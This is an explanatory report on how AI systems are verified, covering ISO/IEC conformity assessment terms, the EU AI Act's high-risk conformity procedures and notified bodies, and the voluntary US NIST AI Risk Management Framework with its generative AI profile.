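# Verifying AI systems: mandatory conformity assessment, voluntary risk frameworks and government testing

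## What it means to verify an AI system

Verifying an AI system means gathering evidence on whether the maker's claims about the system, or about its own organisation, are true. Governments and standards bodies have developed three main ways to do this. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, a class defined mainly by intended use, to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. The United States relies on a voluntary risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards. In Britain, the United States and several other countries, government institutes test the most capable AI models.

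Here, a model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A system is the product built around one or more models, including its user interface, filters, data and instructions. One model can be used in thousands of systems, so testing the model does not show how any one of them behaves.

### Why buyers and the public need a check

The maker of an AI system knows far more about it than anyone else does. A company that sells software for sorting job applications knows which data it used for training, which tests it ran and which results it left out of its marketing. The employer who buys the software sees a demonstration, and the applicant may not know that software was used. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and it causes harm even where most makers are honest. Buyers who cannot tell careful work from careless work will not pay extra for care,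 so careful makers bear a cost that their careless competitors avoid.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, argued in its *Recommendations* (2024) that consumers, workers, regulators and shareholders need reliable information to make choices about AI, and that makers should be accountable for their claims. It wanted audits to be able to test, at a minimum, claims about a system's fitness for purpose, its performance, and the processes and controls around it. It also wanted auditors to apply substantive criteria regardless of what the maker had claimed, because a company that claims very little will pass an audit that checks only its claims.

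### Five questions to ask of any check

Checks on AI differ so much in legal form that their names are a poor guide to what they involve. Five questions make it possible to compare them:

1. Who checks?
2. What do they examine: an organisation's processes, a particular system, a model's behaviour or a public claim?
3. Against what criterion?
4. When?
5. What follows from failure?

Much of the vocabulary for answering questions about verification already exists in standard 17000, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards for worldwide use. The standard, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The process can also show that the object does not meet the requirements.

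Checks are classed as first-, second- or third-party according to who does them. In a first-party check, the maker or owner examines its own product or organisation, or hires a consultant who acts for it and under its control. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user interest in the object or represents people who do. The most familiar example is a customer auditing its supplier, but ISO/IEC also list consumer groups and regulators who enforce laws protecting consumers and the public. By that reasoning, a government institute that tests AI models to protect the public is closer to a second party than to a third, even if it has no tie to the developer. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

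Independence and impartiality are separate properties in this vocabulary. An assessor is independent if the company under assessment has no control or authority over it, and impartial if it is objective about the result. An auditing firm can be independent without being impartial, since it may hope that the client will hire it again. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) reports that several organisations that advised the US government raised this concern, saying that auditors who satisfy every formal rule on independence may still become "captured" by those who pay them.

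A conformity assessment can cover almost anything, including a product, a process, a design, a person, an organisation or a claim. For AI, what a good result shows depends on which of these was assessed. An assessor of processes might ask whether the company has put someone in charge of investigating complaints. An assessor of a particular system might check whether a recruitment tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Someone testing a model's behaviour might try to get instructions for making a weapon out of it, and someone checking a public claim might ask whether the outside testing that a company advertised took place. A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others, since a company with excellent procedures can still sell a bad product.

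The method of examination varies too. Testing means determining a characteristic of the object by a set procedure. An audit is broader. The auditor collects information and judges objectively how far the object meets requirements fixed in advance. AI developers and government institutes more often use the term "evaluation" for a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation need not include a verdict. For example, it may show that a model correctly answers 60% of a set of difficult virology questions, while someone else decides whether that score is too high.

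"Verification" has a narrower meaning in the ISO/IEC vocabulary than in ordinary speech. Verifying a claim means confirming that it is true of past events or existing results. If a claim is about an intended future use, an assessor can confirm only that it is plausible, which is called "validation". An assessor could therefore verify a developer's statement that it tested a model for bias before release, but could only validate its statement that the model will treat hospital patients fairly.

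An AI system is verified against a "specified requirement", which is a need or expectation stated in a law, a standard or another document. The requirement may be general ("the system shall be accurate") or detailed (an error rate, a data set and a way of measuring). General requirements leave more to the assessor's judgement, so two competent assessors may disagree about the same system.

A check can come before a product goes on sale, afterwards, or at intervals. ISO/IEC call it surveillance when an assessor repeats its checks to keep an earlier finding valid. The finding takes the form of an attestation, a statement that the object has met the requirements. This is called a declaration if the maker issues it and a certification if a third party does. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of assessment. It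 exists because a buyer who cannot judge a product usually cannot judge the firm that certified it either.

If a system fails an assessment, the body that issued its statement can suspend or withdraw that statement. Any further penalty has to come from outside the assessment, because an attestation is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. A law may bar the product from the market, a customer may cancel an order, or a newspaper may report the result. Under a purely voluntary scheme, failure may have no consequences.

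### From the New Approach to the CE mark

The EU's method of checking AI systems extends one it has used for physical goods since 1985. That earlier method arose from a trade problem. The European Community, as the EU was then known, used to write product laws in full technical detail, and until 1986 its member states had to agree on them unanimously. Few laws passed, and differing national rules kept goods from crossing borders. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled on one such barrier, a German rule that kept out Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. The court held that a member state could block goods lawfully sold in another only if they failed requirements essential to a public interest such as health. European law therefore needed to contain only the essential requirements. The judgment did not settle how an authority in one country could trust a product it had never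 examined.

Ministers responded by adopting the "New Approach" in the Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985). It has four principles. The law sets only the essential requirements, and standards bodies write the technical specifications. Those specifications stay voluntary, but national authorities must presume that a product made to a harmonised standard meets the essential requirements which that standard covers. A harmonised standard is one written at the European Commission's request to support the law.

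A wooden toy train illustrates the steps. The law requires, in general terms, that the train must not choke a small child. A standard makes this measurable by specifying how small a detachable part may be and how hard a tester must pull on the wheels. A maker that follows the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity, and can normally do its own checks and sign a declaration. If the standard does not fit a new design, the maker may still sell the train but has to prove that it is safe, which under the 1985 scheme requires an attestation from an independent body. Either way, the maker finishes by putting the letters "CE" on the toy. No public authority awards this mark, which is the maker's own statement that the product meets the EU rules that apply to it.

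Because most goods reach the shops without official approval, the authorities do much of their work afterwards, through spot checks. If an inspector finds a dangerous train, the member state must take it off the market, even if its paperwork is in order, and tell the Commission what it has done and what caused the danger. The Council of the European Union allowed for three causes: the product met neither a standard nor the essential requirements, the maker applied a standard wrongly, or the standard itself was deficient. In the last case, the Commission can withdraw the standard's legal effect so that nobody else can rely on it. The presumption of conformity can therefore be corrected, though usually only after someone has noticed a harm or a hazard.

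The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) writes many of these standards. Its *The 'New Approach'* explains that the system applies across the whole European Economic Area, including Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. About 27 directives came to follow the pattern, far fewer than the roughly 700 detailed directives of the older kind, but each of the newer ones covered a broad class of products or hazards.

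Standards alone soon proved insufficient to make national authorities trust each other's products, so the Community added common rules on assessment from 1989 onwards. In 2008 the EU recast these arrangements as the New Legislative Framework. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's national accreditation body, describes the framework's two main parts. One is a regulation on accreditation, under which a single non-profit public authority in each country assesses and monitors the private bodies that assess products. The other is a template for future product laws, which sets out eight assessment procedures, called modules and lettered A to H. Under module A, the maker does the whole check. In the most demanding version of module H, an outside body examines the product's design and approves and monitors the maker's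 quality management system.

Where a law requires outside assessment, the maker must use a notified body, an assessment organisation that a member state has designated and reported to the Commission. Accreditation is the preferred way for such a body to prove its competence. The maker chooses and pays the notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticised the AI Act for relying on private assessors who have contracts with the companies they assess.

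The framework now covers far more than toys. *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a summary from ICAEW, the English and Welsh institute of chartered accountants, lists machinery, medical equipment, gas appliances, pressure equipment and drones among the goods that carry the CE mark. The European Commission (2025) counted 30 legal acts based on the 2008 blueprint when it opened a consultation on revising it, and named the "inadequate practices of notified bodies" among the faults it wanted to correct. Another reason for reform is the volume of cheap goods that consumers order directly from abroad, as Ashton (2026) explained to members of the European Parliament in *European product act*. In June 2026 it was still unclear whether the planned reforms would come as one law or several.

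### Why AI is harder to check than a toy

A tester can examine a few toy trains and learn about thousands, because they come off the same production line and a child can use them in only a limited number of ways. Copies of a piece of software are identical, so the tester's main choice is which situations to try, and for AI that list has no natural end. A model may refuse a dangerous request and then comply when the user rewords it. A recruitment tool may work well for office jobs in one country and badly for warehouse jobs in another. To find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully in a given setting, an assessor may need test data from that setting, and NTIA found that many organisations do not have such data.

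AI products also change after sale. *The 2022 Blue Guide*, a note by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran on the European Commission's guidance, explains when EU product law treats an altered physical product as new and requires a new assessment. The change must affect the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, it must alter the hazard or increase the risk, and someone must be supplying the altered product or putting it into service. This test is workable for a rebuilt machine but harder to apply to an AI system, which its maker may update every few weeks and which may contain a model that another supplier also changes. It is often hard to tell in advance whether an update will alter the risk, and finding out may take much of the testing that a full assessment would require.

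When a product keeps changing, an assessor would want to examine how the maker manages changes as well as the product itself. Jacobs and colleagues found that several European assessment modules for physical products, including B, C, F and G, do not require an audit of the maker's quality management. Omitting the audit is reasonable for a toy train but more serious for a machine whose safety depends on software that the maker will retrain.

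Verification also requires criteria. The European method works because standards turn the law's general requirements into criteria that testers can apply, but for AI such standards have often been missing. NTIA observed in 2024 that companies were already commissioning AI audits while standards bodies were still writing the technical standards. It asked auditors without an agreed standard to disclose their methods so that others could judge them. European standards take six years on average to develop. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported in October that the Commission wanted to cut this to four years and clarify when "common specifications" could fill in for a standard that is not ready. Even four years is a long time in AI, where the leading developers replace their best models several times a year.

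Qualified assessors were also scarce, at least when NTIA took evidence for its 2024 findings. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, told the agency that expertise was concentrated in private laboratories and that the biggest companies and a few universities held most of the computing power needed for large tests. Databricks, a data and AI company, concluded that the field was too immature for compulsory third-party audits. NTIA partly agreed. It doubted that the government could yet require audits of every high-risk system, but expected legal requirements to make the field mature faster, because few people train as auditors when no one is required to hire them. Strict rules on who may audit would protect quality but shrink the supply of auditors further. NTIA thought the most important safeguard, with or without a licensing scheme, might be for auditors to publish their aims and methods.

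## The EU makes AI subject to product conformity rules (2021–2024)

In June 2024, the EU adopted the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. The Act made assessment compulsory, using the method that European law already applied to toys, lifts and medical devices. That year, NTIA still doubted that the US government could require audits of every high-risk AI system.

### Why the Commission turned to product law

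Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, traces the AI Act to 2018, when the Commission adopted an AI strategy and asked an expert group to write ethics guidelines. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, had just taken effect, and the Commission planned no further regulation. It changed course after the expert group pointed out gaps in existing law and civil society organisations called for binding duties. Some companies also wanted legal certainty. The Commission outlined a possible law in a White Paper in February 2020 and published a full draft in April 2021.

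Smuha attributes the draft to two concerns. Existing law did not fully cover the harm that AI could do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, especially privacy and non-discrimination. The Commission also feared that member states would write their own AI rules and split the European market, as national product rules had done before 1985. Product law had already proved effective against that kind of split.

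The Commission also had a practical reason to build its draft on the New Legislative Framework. Medical devices and other products that needed an assessment under existing law could contain AI, and a separate AI law might have forced their makers through two assessments. Jacobs and colleagues found that the White Paper already aimed to avoid this by adding the AI checks to the existing assessments, which required the AI law to share its concepts and procedures with the product laws.

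Product law was an imperfect fit for AI because it had developed mainly to prevent physical injury and damage. The AI Act uses the same method to protect fundamental rights, such as a job applicant's right not to be rejected because of her sex. Testers have much less practice in measuring discrimination than in checking whether the wheels come off a toy train.

The procedure for high-risk systems changed little during three years of negotiation, but legislators changed other parts of the draft. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they added separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which the draft had not covered. They let providers argue that a system in a listed field is not high-risk, and required some users to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They also raised the highest fine from €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover to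 €35 million or 7%.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act again in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the whole Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the amended procedure. The regulation also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so no provider has yet had to complete the procedure. Arguments about how well it will work therefore rest on its wording and on experience with other products.

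### Which systems count as high-risk

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. Article 6 classifies a system as high-risk either because it is part of a regulated product or because its intended use appears on a list.

AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if a law listed in the Act's Annex I requires a third party to assess that product. The 2026 amendments clarified that AI is not a safety component if it only adds convenience, efficiency or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

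Section A of Annex I now lists 11 laws on products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B lists the laws on cars, trains, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery. For Section B products, the Act's requirements take effect only once the EU has written them into the law on that product.

Jacobs and colleagues argue that this part of the classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI. Whether an AI component counts as high-risk depends on how an existing law treats the product it belongs to, and only partly on what the AI does.

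The list of uses in Annex III covers eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It includes software that filters job applications, marks exams, scores people's credit, sets the price of life insurance or ranks emergency calls.

A provider can take its system out of the class by concluding that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One of four conditions must apply:

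- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review;
- it only prepares for an assessment in one of the listed fields.

A tool that converts CVs into a common format might qualify for an exemption from high-risk status, but a system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, always remains high-risk.

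The provider makes this judgement itself and must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. Since the 2026 amendments, the entry has to name the condition the provider relies on but no longer has to summarise the grounds. National authorities can demand the full reasoning, overrule the judgement, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### What the provider must build and record

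Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself, which apply in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, would first identify foreseeable risks, such as unfair rejection of older applicants. It would estimate those risks for normal use and for foreseeable misuse, such as an employer letting the tool reject applicants without anyone reading their applications. It would then reduce the risks through better design where feasible, and otherwise through safeguards, instructions and training. Before sale, it must test the tool against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act does not define how much risk that is.

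Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also consider where and how customers will use the system. A provider that trained the recruitment tool only on American applications would struggle to show that the tool suits employers in Portugal.

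Several requirements are meant to help the people who use the system. It must keep automatic logs (Article 12), and its instructions must state its accuracy and known limitations (Article 13). The people who oversee it must be able to interpret its output, guard against relying on that output too much, overrule it and stop the system (Article 14). If a system identifies people remotely, for example by recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

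Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but neither it nor any other article sets a maximum error rate. As under the New Approach, standards have to supply the detail.

Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for running its own organisation. The article lists 13 elements, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting, a procedure for managing modifications such as software updates, and a division of responsibilities among managers and staff. EN 18286 is the European standard intended to turn this list into requirements that an auditor can check.

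All this evidence goes into a technical file (Article 11 and Annex IV). The file describes the main design choices, the computing resources, the origin and labelling of the training data, and the test methods. It includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It also lists the harmonised standards the provider applied or, if it applied none, explains how it met the requirements. The provider must keep the file available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

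### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 has three routes: internal control, assessment by a notified body, and the procedure in an existing product law.

**Internal control (Annex VI)** applies to seven of the eight listed fields, all except biometrics. No notified body takes part. The provider only has to verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, judge from its own technical file whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verify that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the file. The Commission may later move these systems to outside assessment, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

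**Assessment by a notified body (Annex VII)** applies to some biometric systems. This field covers remote identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by sensitive characteristics. Providers may choose between Annex VI and Annex VII if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. They must use Annex VII in any of these cases:

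- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- the provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist but the provider has not applied them;
- the EU has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the outside assessment is compulsory only for the restricted part.

Because the standards are late, every biometric provider could have to go to a notified body, and such bodies are scarce. Providers may choose any notified body unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions. In those cases, a market surveillance authority, a public body that inspects products already on sale, takes the notified body's place.

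**The existing product procedure** applies to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I. For example, the maker of software that detects tumours in X-rays follows the procedure for medical devices, and the assessment must also cover the AI requirements. The product procedure also applies if a system falls under both Section A and the list of uses. Some product laws let makers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Makers who add high-risk AI keep that option only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

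In this third route, several of the older procedures did not include a quality management audit. The European Union's 2026 amendments added an assessment of the Article 17 quality management system to the product procedures. The EU described this change as a technical correction.

The amendments also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment that Article 43 requires of certain systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those within very large online platforms or search engines. A notified body still carries out the assessment, acting on the Commission's behalf, and the provider still pays for it.

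A system can reach the market before its assessment is complete only if an authority allows it for a limited time, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life.

### What a notified body may examine

Jacobs and colleagues say that Annex VII is largely the same as the most demanding version of module H. The provider applies to one notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another. The notified body then decides whether the provider's quality management system satisfies Article 17, and gives its reasons.

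It examines the system itself mainly through the technical file, but Osborne Clarke's text of the annex shows that it can go further:

1. It gets full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them for its work, if necessary through a remote connection.
2. It may demand more evidence or further tests from the provider.
3. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
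4. It may ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It must give reasons, and must first have exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity.

A notified body may access the model's inner workings only as a last resort, and laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply. It can run its own tests on the finished system well before that point.

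If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for listed uses and up to five for regulated products. If it fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why. A system that fails because of its training data must be retrained before the provider can reapply. After approval, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management and may retest the system. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements, and the provider can appeal.

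Several rules are meant to offset the provider's power to choose and pay its assessor. A notified body must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and may not offer consultancy services that conflict with its role. It must tell other notified bodies about the certificates it refuses, so that a rejected provider cannot apply to another body without that body knowing about the refusal. A member state can withdraw the designation of a notified body that fails in its duties, and the Commission can do so if the member state does not act.

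### Declaration, CE mark, registration and later changes

After the assessment, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47, taking legal responsibility for meeting the requirements. It then adds the CE mark (Article 48), which can be digital for software. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number appears beside the mark.

For listed uses, the provider must also register the system before it goes on sale (Article 49). Most entries in the EU database are public and include the system's purpose, the declaration, any certificate and usually the instructions for use. A journalist could therefore look up the accuracy a provider claims for its recruitment tool, but not the test reports behind the claim. Entries for police, migration and border systems are in a section only the authorities can see, and critical infrastructure systems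 are listed in national registers.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if it is made after sale, the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn while in use, its provider can describe the expected changes in the technical file at the outset, and those changes then do not count as substantial.

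This definition avoids a full assessment for every software update, but it relies on the judgment of whoever applies it. Under Annex VII, the provider must report relevant changes to the notified body, which decides whether a new assessment is necessary or an addition to the certificate is enough. Under internal control, the provider makes that decision itself.

A company that modifies another maker's system, for example by turning a general office assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, becomes the provider and takes on its duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original maker must give the new provider technical documentation, information on known failures and access for testing, unless the maker had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

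### Checks after the sale

A provider must continue to collect and analyse data on how its system performs (Article 72). It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, so a provider may have to report unlawful discrimination by its recruitment tool.

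National market surveillance authorities can see more than the public. Providers must give them full access to documentation and to training and test data when the authorities need it for their work. Authorities can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess conformity and other tests and checks have proved insufficient. When an authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the provider does not comply, the authority can ban the system from its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, and the Commission settles any dispute. As with toys, authorities can also act against a system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

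The largest fine, which Smuha puts at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, applies to practices that the Act bans. Article 99 sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two figures. For the last two kinds of breach, the limit is the lower figure for small companies and, since 2026, for somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps.

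### The objection to self-assessment

Under internal control, the company that profits from a system decides whether it passes. Critics consider this too weak for software that affects people's jobs, education and public benefits. The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment as a starting point because professional certifiers have more experience with product safety than with the kinds of risk these systems pose. Defenders can add that providers who assess their own systems must sign a declaration, keep their evidence for ten years and show it to authorities that can impose fines. Makers of many CE-marked goods work under similar rules.

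How convincing this is depends on whether anyone notices when a provider gets it wrong. Parents know when a toy injures their child, but an applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool may know only that she did not get the job, and her case alone would prove little. Someone would have to compare the results of many applicants, and the authorities have the power to do that but may lack the staff.

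Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders, and life and health insurers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system in most of the listed fields. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority. Ordinary private employers have no such duty, so the provider may be the only one to have examined a recruitment tool's effects on rights before an employer starts using it.

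Annex VI also gives little guidance on how a conscientious provider should carry out the check. Researchers began to fill this gap while the Act was still a draft. Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022), in *capAI*, turned the draft into a procedure that produces three documents:

- an internal review protocol, which takes staff through the system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement;
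- a summary datasheet, with the information for the EU database;
- an external scorecard, which a company can publish to inform customers about the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

capAI showed that a company could organise much of its self-assessment before any harmonised standards existed. It could not supply the missing criteria. Someone reading a completed protocol might learn that the company chose a measure of fairness and met its own target, but could not tell whether that target was high enough to satisfy the law. Jacobs and colleagues identify another limitation, which capAI shares with a 2024 study by Thelisson and Verma. Both relied on earlier drafts of the Act, and neither examined in detail how the various product laws determine which procedure applies.

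### The objection to private standard-setting

In practice, European standards bodies such as CEN decide much of what is good enough. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that these private organisations would be writing the real rules, although they had little experience with fundamental rights. A standard for a recruitment tool might have to specify how large a difference between men's and women's success rates is tolerable, or how much accuracy a provider should give up to reduce it. These questions are as much political as technical, but elected politicians would have little say in the answers because the European Parliament cannot veto a harmonised standard.

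Some provisions of the Act respond to this objection. Harmonised standards remain voluntary, and participants in standard-setting must seek a balanced representation of interests. The Commission can adopt common specifications if the relevant standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". It can also withdraw the legal effect of a faulty standard, as it can with toy standards.

The Commission can adopt common specifications only if the EU has not published a reference to a harmonised standard on the same requirements and does not expect to within a reasonable time. It therefore has to spot any weakness in a standard before accepting it. After that, it depends mainly on the procedure for faulty standards, which is likely to start only once someone has found a problem in a system on sale. Voluntary standards also strongly influence providers in practice, because a provider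 that departs from them must prove by other means that it meets the Act's general requirements.

### What an outside assessor can miss

Requiring a notified body for every high-risk system would not solve all of these problems, as a breast implant scandal showed. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, was responsible for assessing PIP's quality management. Its staff visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. They never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010.

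Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for compensation, and the German courts referred the case to the European Court of Justice. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the court held that the law then in force placed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court held that national law determines whether patients could claim damages from a notified body that had failed in its duties.

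An AI provider could cheat in a similar way by showing the notified body one version of a model and selling another. Annex VII offers some protection, since the notified body can examine the training data and must run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. But the annex does not require unannounced visits, and further tests during the periodic audits are optional.

EU law on medical devices has become stricter since the PIP scandal. Under the main procedure for auditing a maker's quality management, notified bodies must visit unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The same rule will apply to AI in medical devices that follow this procedure, but not to face recognition systems assessed under Annex VII. Market surveillance authorities are responsible for surprise checks on those systems. They can inspect premises without warning and obtain samples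 under a cover identity, and the AI Act allows them to use both powers remotely.

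## The US framework for managing AI risk and its legal weight (2021–2026)

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's conformity assessment. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021, Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Colorado and Texas later made that framework part of a legal defence for companies accused of breaking their AI laws. Colorado has since repealed its version.

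NIST developed the framework with the organisations likely to use it. The agency issued a request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) described the framework as the culmination of an 18-month project.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be.

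### Four functions

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome an organisation should achieve. The maker of a recruitment tool might use the four functions as follows.

Govern concerns the whole organisation. The company would keep an inventory of its AI systems (Govern 1.6) and have its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (2.3). It would prepare for failures in high-risk data or AI systems from suppliers (6.2), and plan how to retire its own systems safely (1.7).

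Map concerns the particular tool and its setting. The company would record the tool's purpose, its users and the laws that apply to it (Map 1.1), and decide how much risk it will accept (1.5). It would then estimate the likelihood and size of each benefit and harm, using evidence such as public incident reports and feedback from outsiders (5.1). It should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead, and it may conclude that AI is the wrong solution.

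Under Measure, the company would choose metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and write down any risks it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1). It would test the tool in conditions similar to those in which employers will use it (2.3), evaluate it for bias (2.11), and give applicants a way to report problems and appeal against results (3.3). NIST also recommends a human baseline, so the company would compare the tool's error rate with that of human recruiters. NIST warns that such comparisons are difficult because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

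Under Manage, the company acts on the results, deciding whether the tool achieves its purpose and whether to proceed (Manage 1.1). It can respond to a serious risk by reducing it, transferring it to someone else, avoiding it or accepting it (1.3). It names the people responsible for switching off a tool that behaves in unintended ways (2.4), and tells affected communities about incidents and errors (4.3).

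Once organisations have a governance structure under Govern, they can carry out the other functions in any order, although NIST expects most to start with Map. They should return to each function as the system and its uses change. The Playbook, an online companion, suggests actions for each subcategory and is also voluntary.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

The Measure function needs something to measure, and for this NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

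- **valid and reliable:** it does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing so;
- **safe:** it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions;
- **secure and resilient:** it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them;
- **accountable and transparent:** people can get information about the system and its outputs, and about who made the decisions behind it;
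- **explainable and interpretable:** people can learn how the system reached an output and what that output means;
- **privacy-enhanced:** its design protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their data;
- **fair, with harmful bias managed:** its makers have dealt with discrimination and other harmful bias.

Validity and reliability are the basis for the other characteristics, since a hiring tool that is secure and private but picks the wrong candidates is useless. Fairness requires more than equal results for different groups. A hiring tool might select men and women at the same rate and still exclude blind applicants who cannot use its interface.

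The characteristics can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. NIST says analysis can reveal such trade-offs but cannot resolve them, because the right balance depends on the values at stake. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

### Profiles and the special risks of generative AI

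Because the framework is general, NIST allows for "profiles" that adapt it to particular settings. A use-case profile might cover hiring or fair housing, while a cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many industries share. An organisation can also describe how it manages AI now in a Current Profile and how it wants to manage it in a Target Profile, then plan how to close the gaps.

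The most important profile so far concerns generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. NIST released it on 26 July 2024. An online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists its 12 risk areas:

1. information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. confabulation, in which a system presents false statements as fact;
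3. dangerous, violent or hateful content;
4. data privacy;
5. environmental impacts;
6. harmful bias;
7. human-AI configuration, which includes people trusting a system too much;
8. information integrity, which includes disinformation;
9. information security;
10. intellectual property;
11. obscene or degrading content;
12. value chain and component integration, meaning risks from parts and data that other companies supply.

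The profile proposes actions for managing these risks, and organisations choose the ones that suit their goals. According to *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST's main web page on the subject, the agency released a concept note in April 2026 for another profile, aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

### No pass mark, certificate or assessor

In the framework, NIST recommends tests at every stage of a system's life, from checking the assumptions behind a design to tracking incidents after release. Under Measure 2.1, an organisation documents its test sets, metrics and tools, which lets a later reader see how it reached its results.

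The organisation also decides which result is good enough. Under Measure 2.6, the maker shows that its system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed the maker's own risk tolerance. NIST does not prescribe that tolerance. It advises organisations to follow any limits set by laws or industry rules, and otherwise to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. Suppose two companies find that their recruitment tools reject older applicants slightly more often than equally qualified younger ones. One withdraws its tool and the other accepts the difference. Both may have followed the framework, although the second may have broken discrimination law.

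Companies do most of the checking themselves. Measure 1.3 recommends regular assessments by independent assessors, internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, or both. NIST observes that independent review can reduce bias and conflicts of interest, but a company can meet this subcategory by using experts from another team. NIST does not inspect companies that use the framework or certify that they follow it. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some frontier models, but not as part of the framework.

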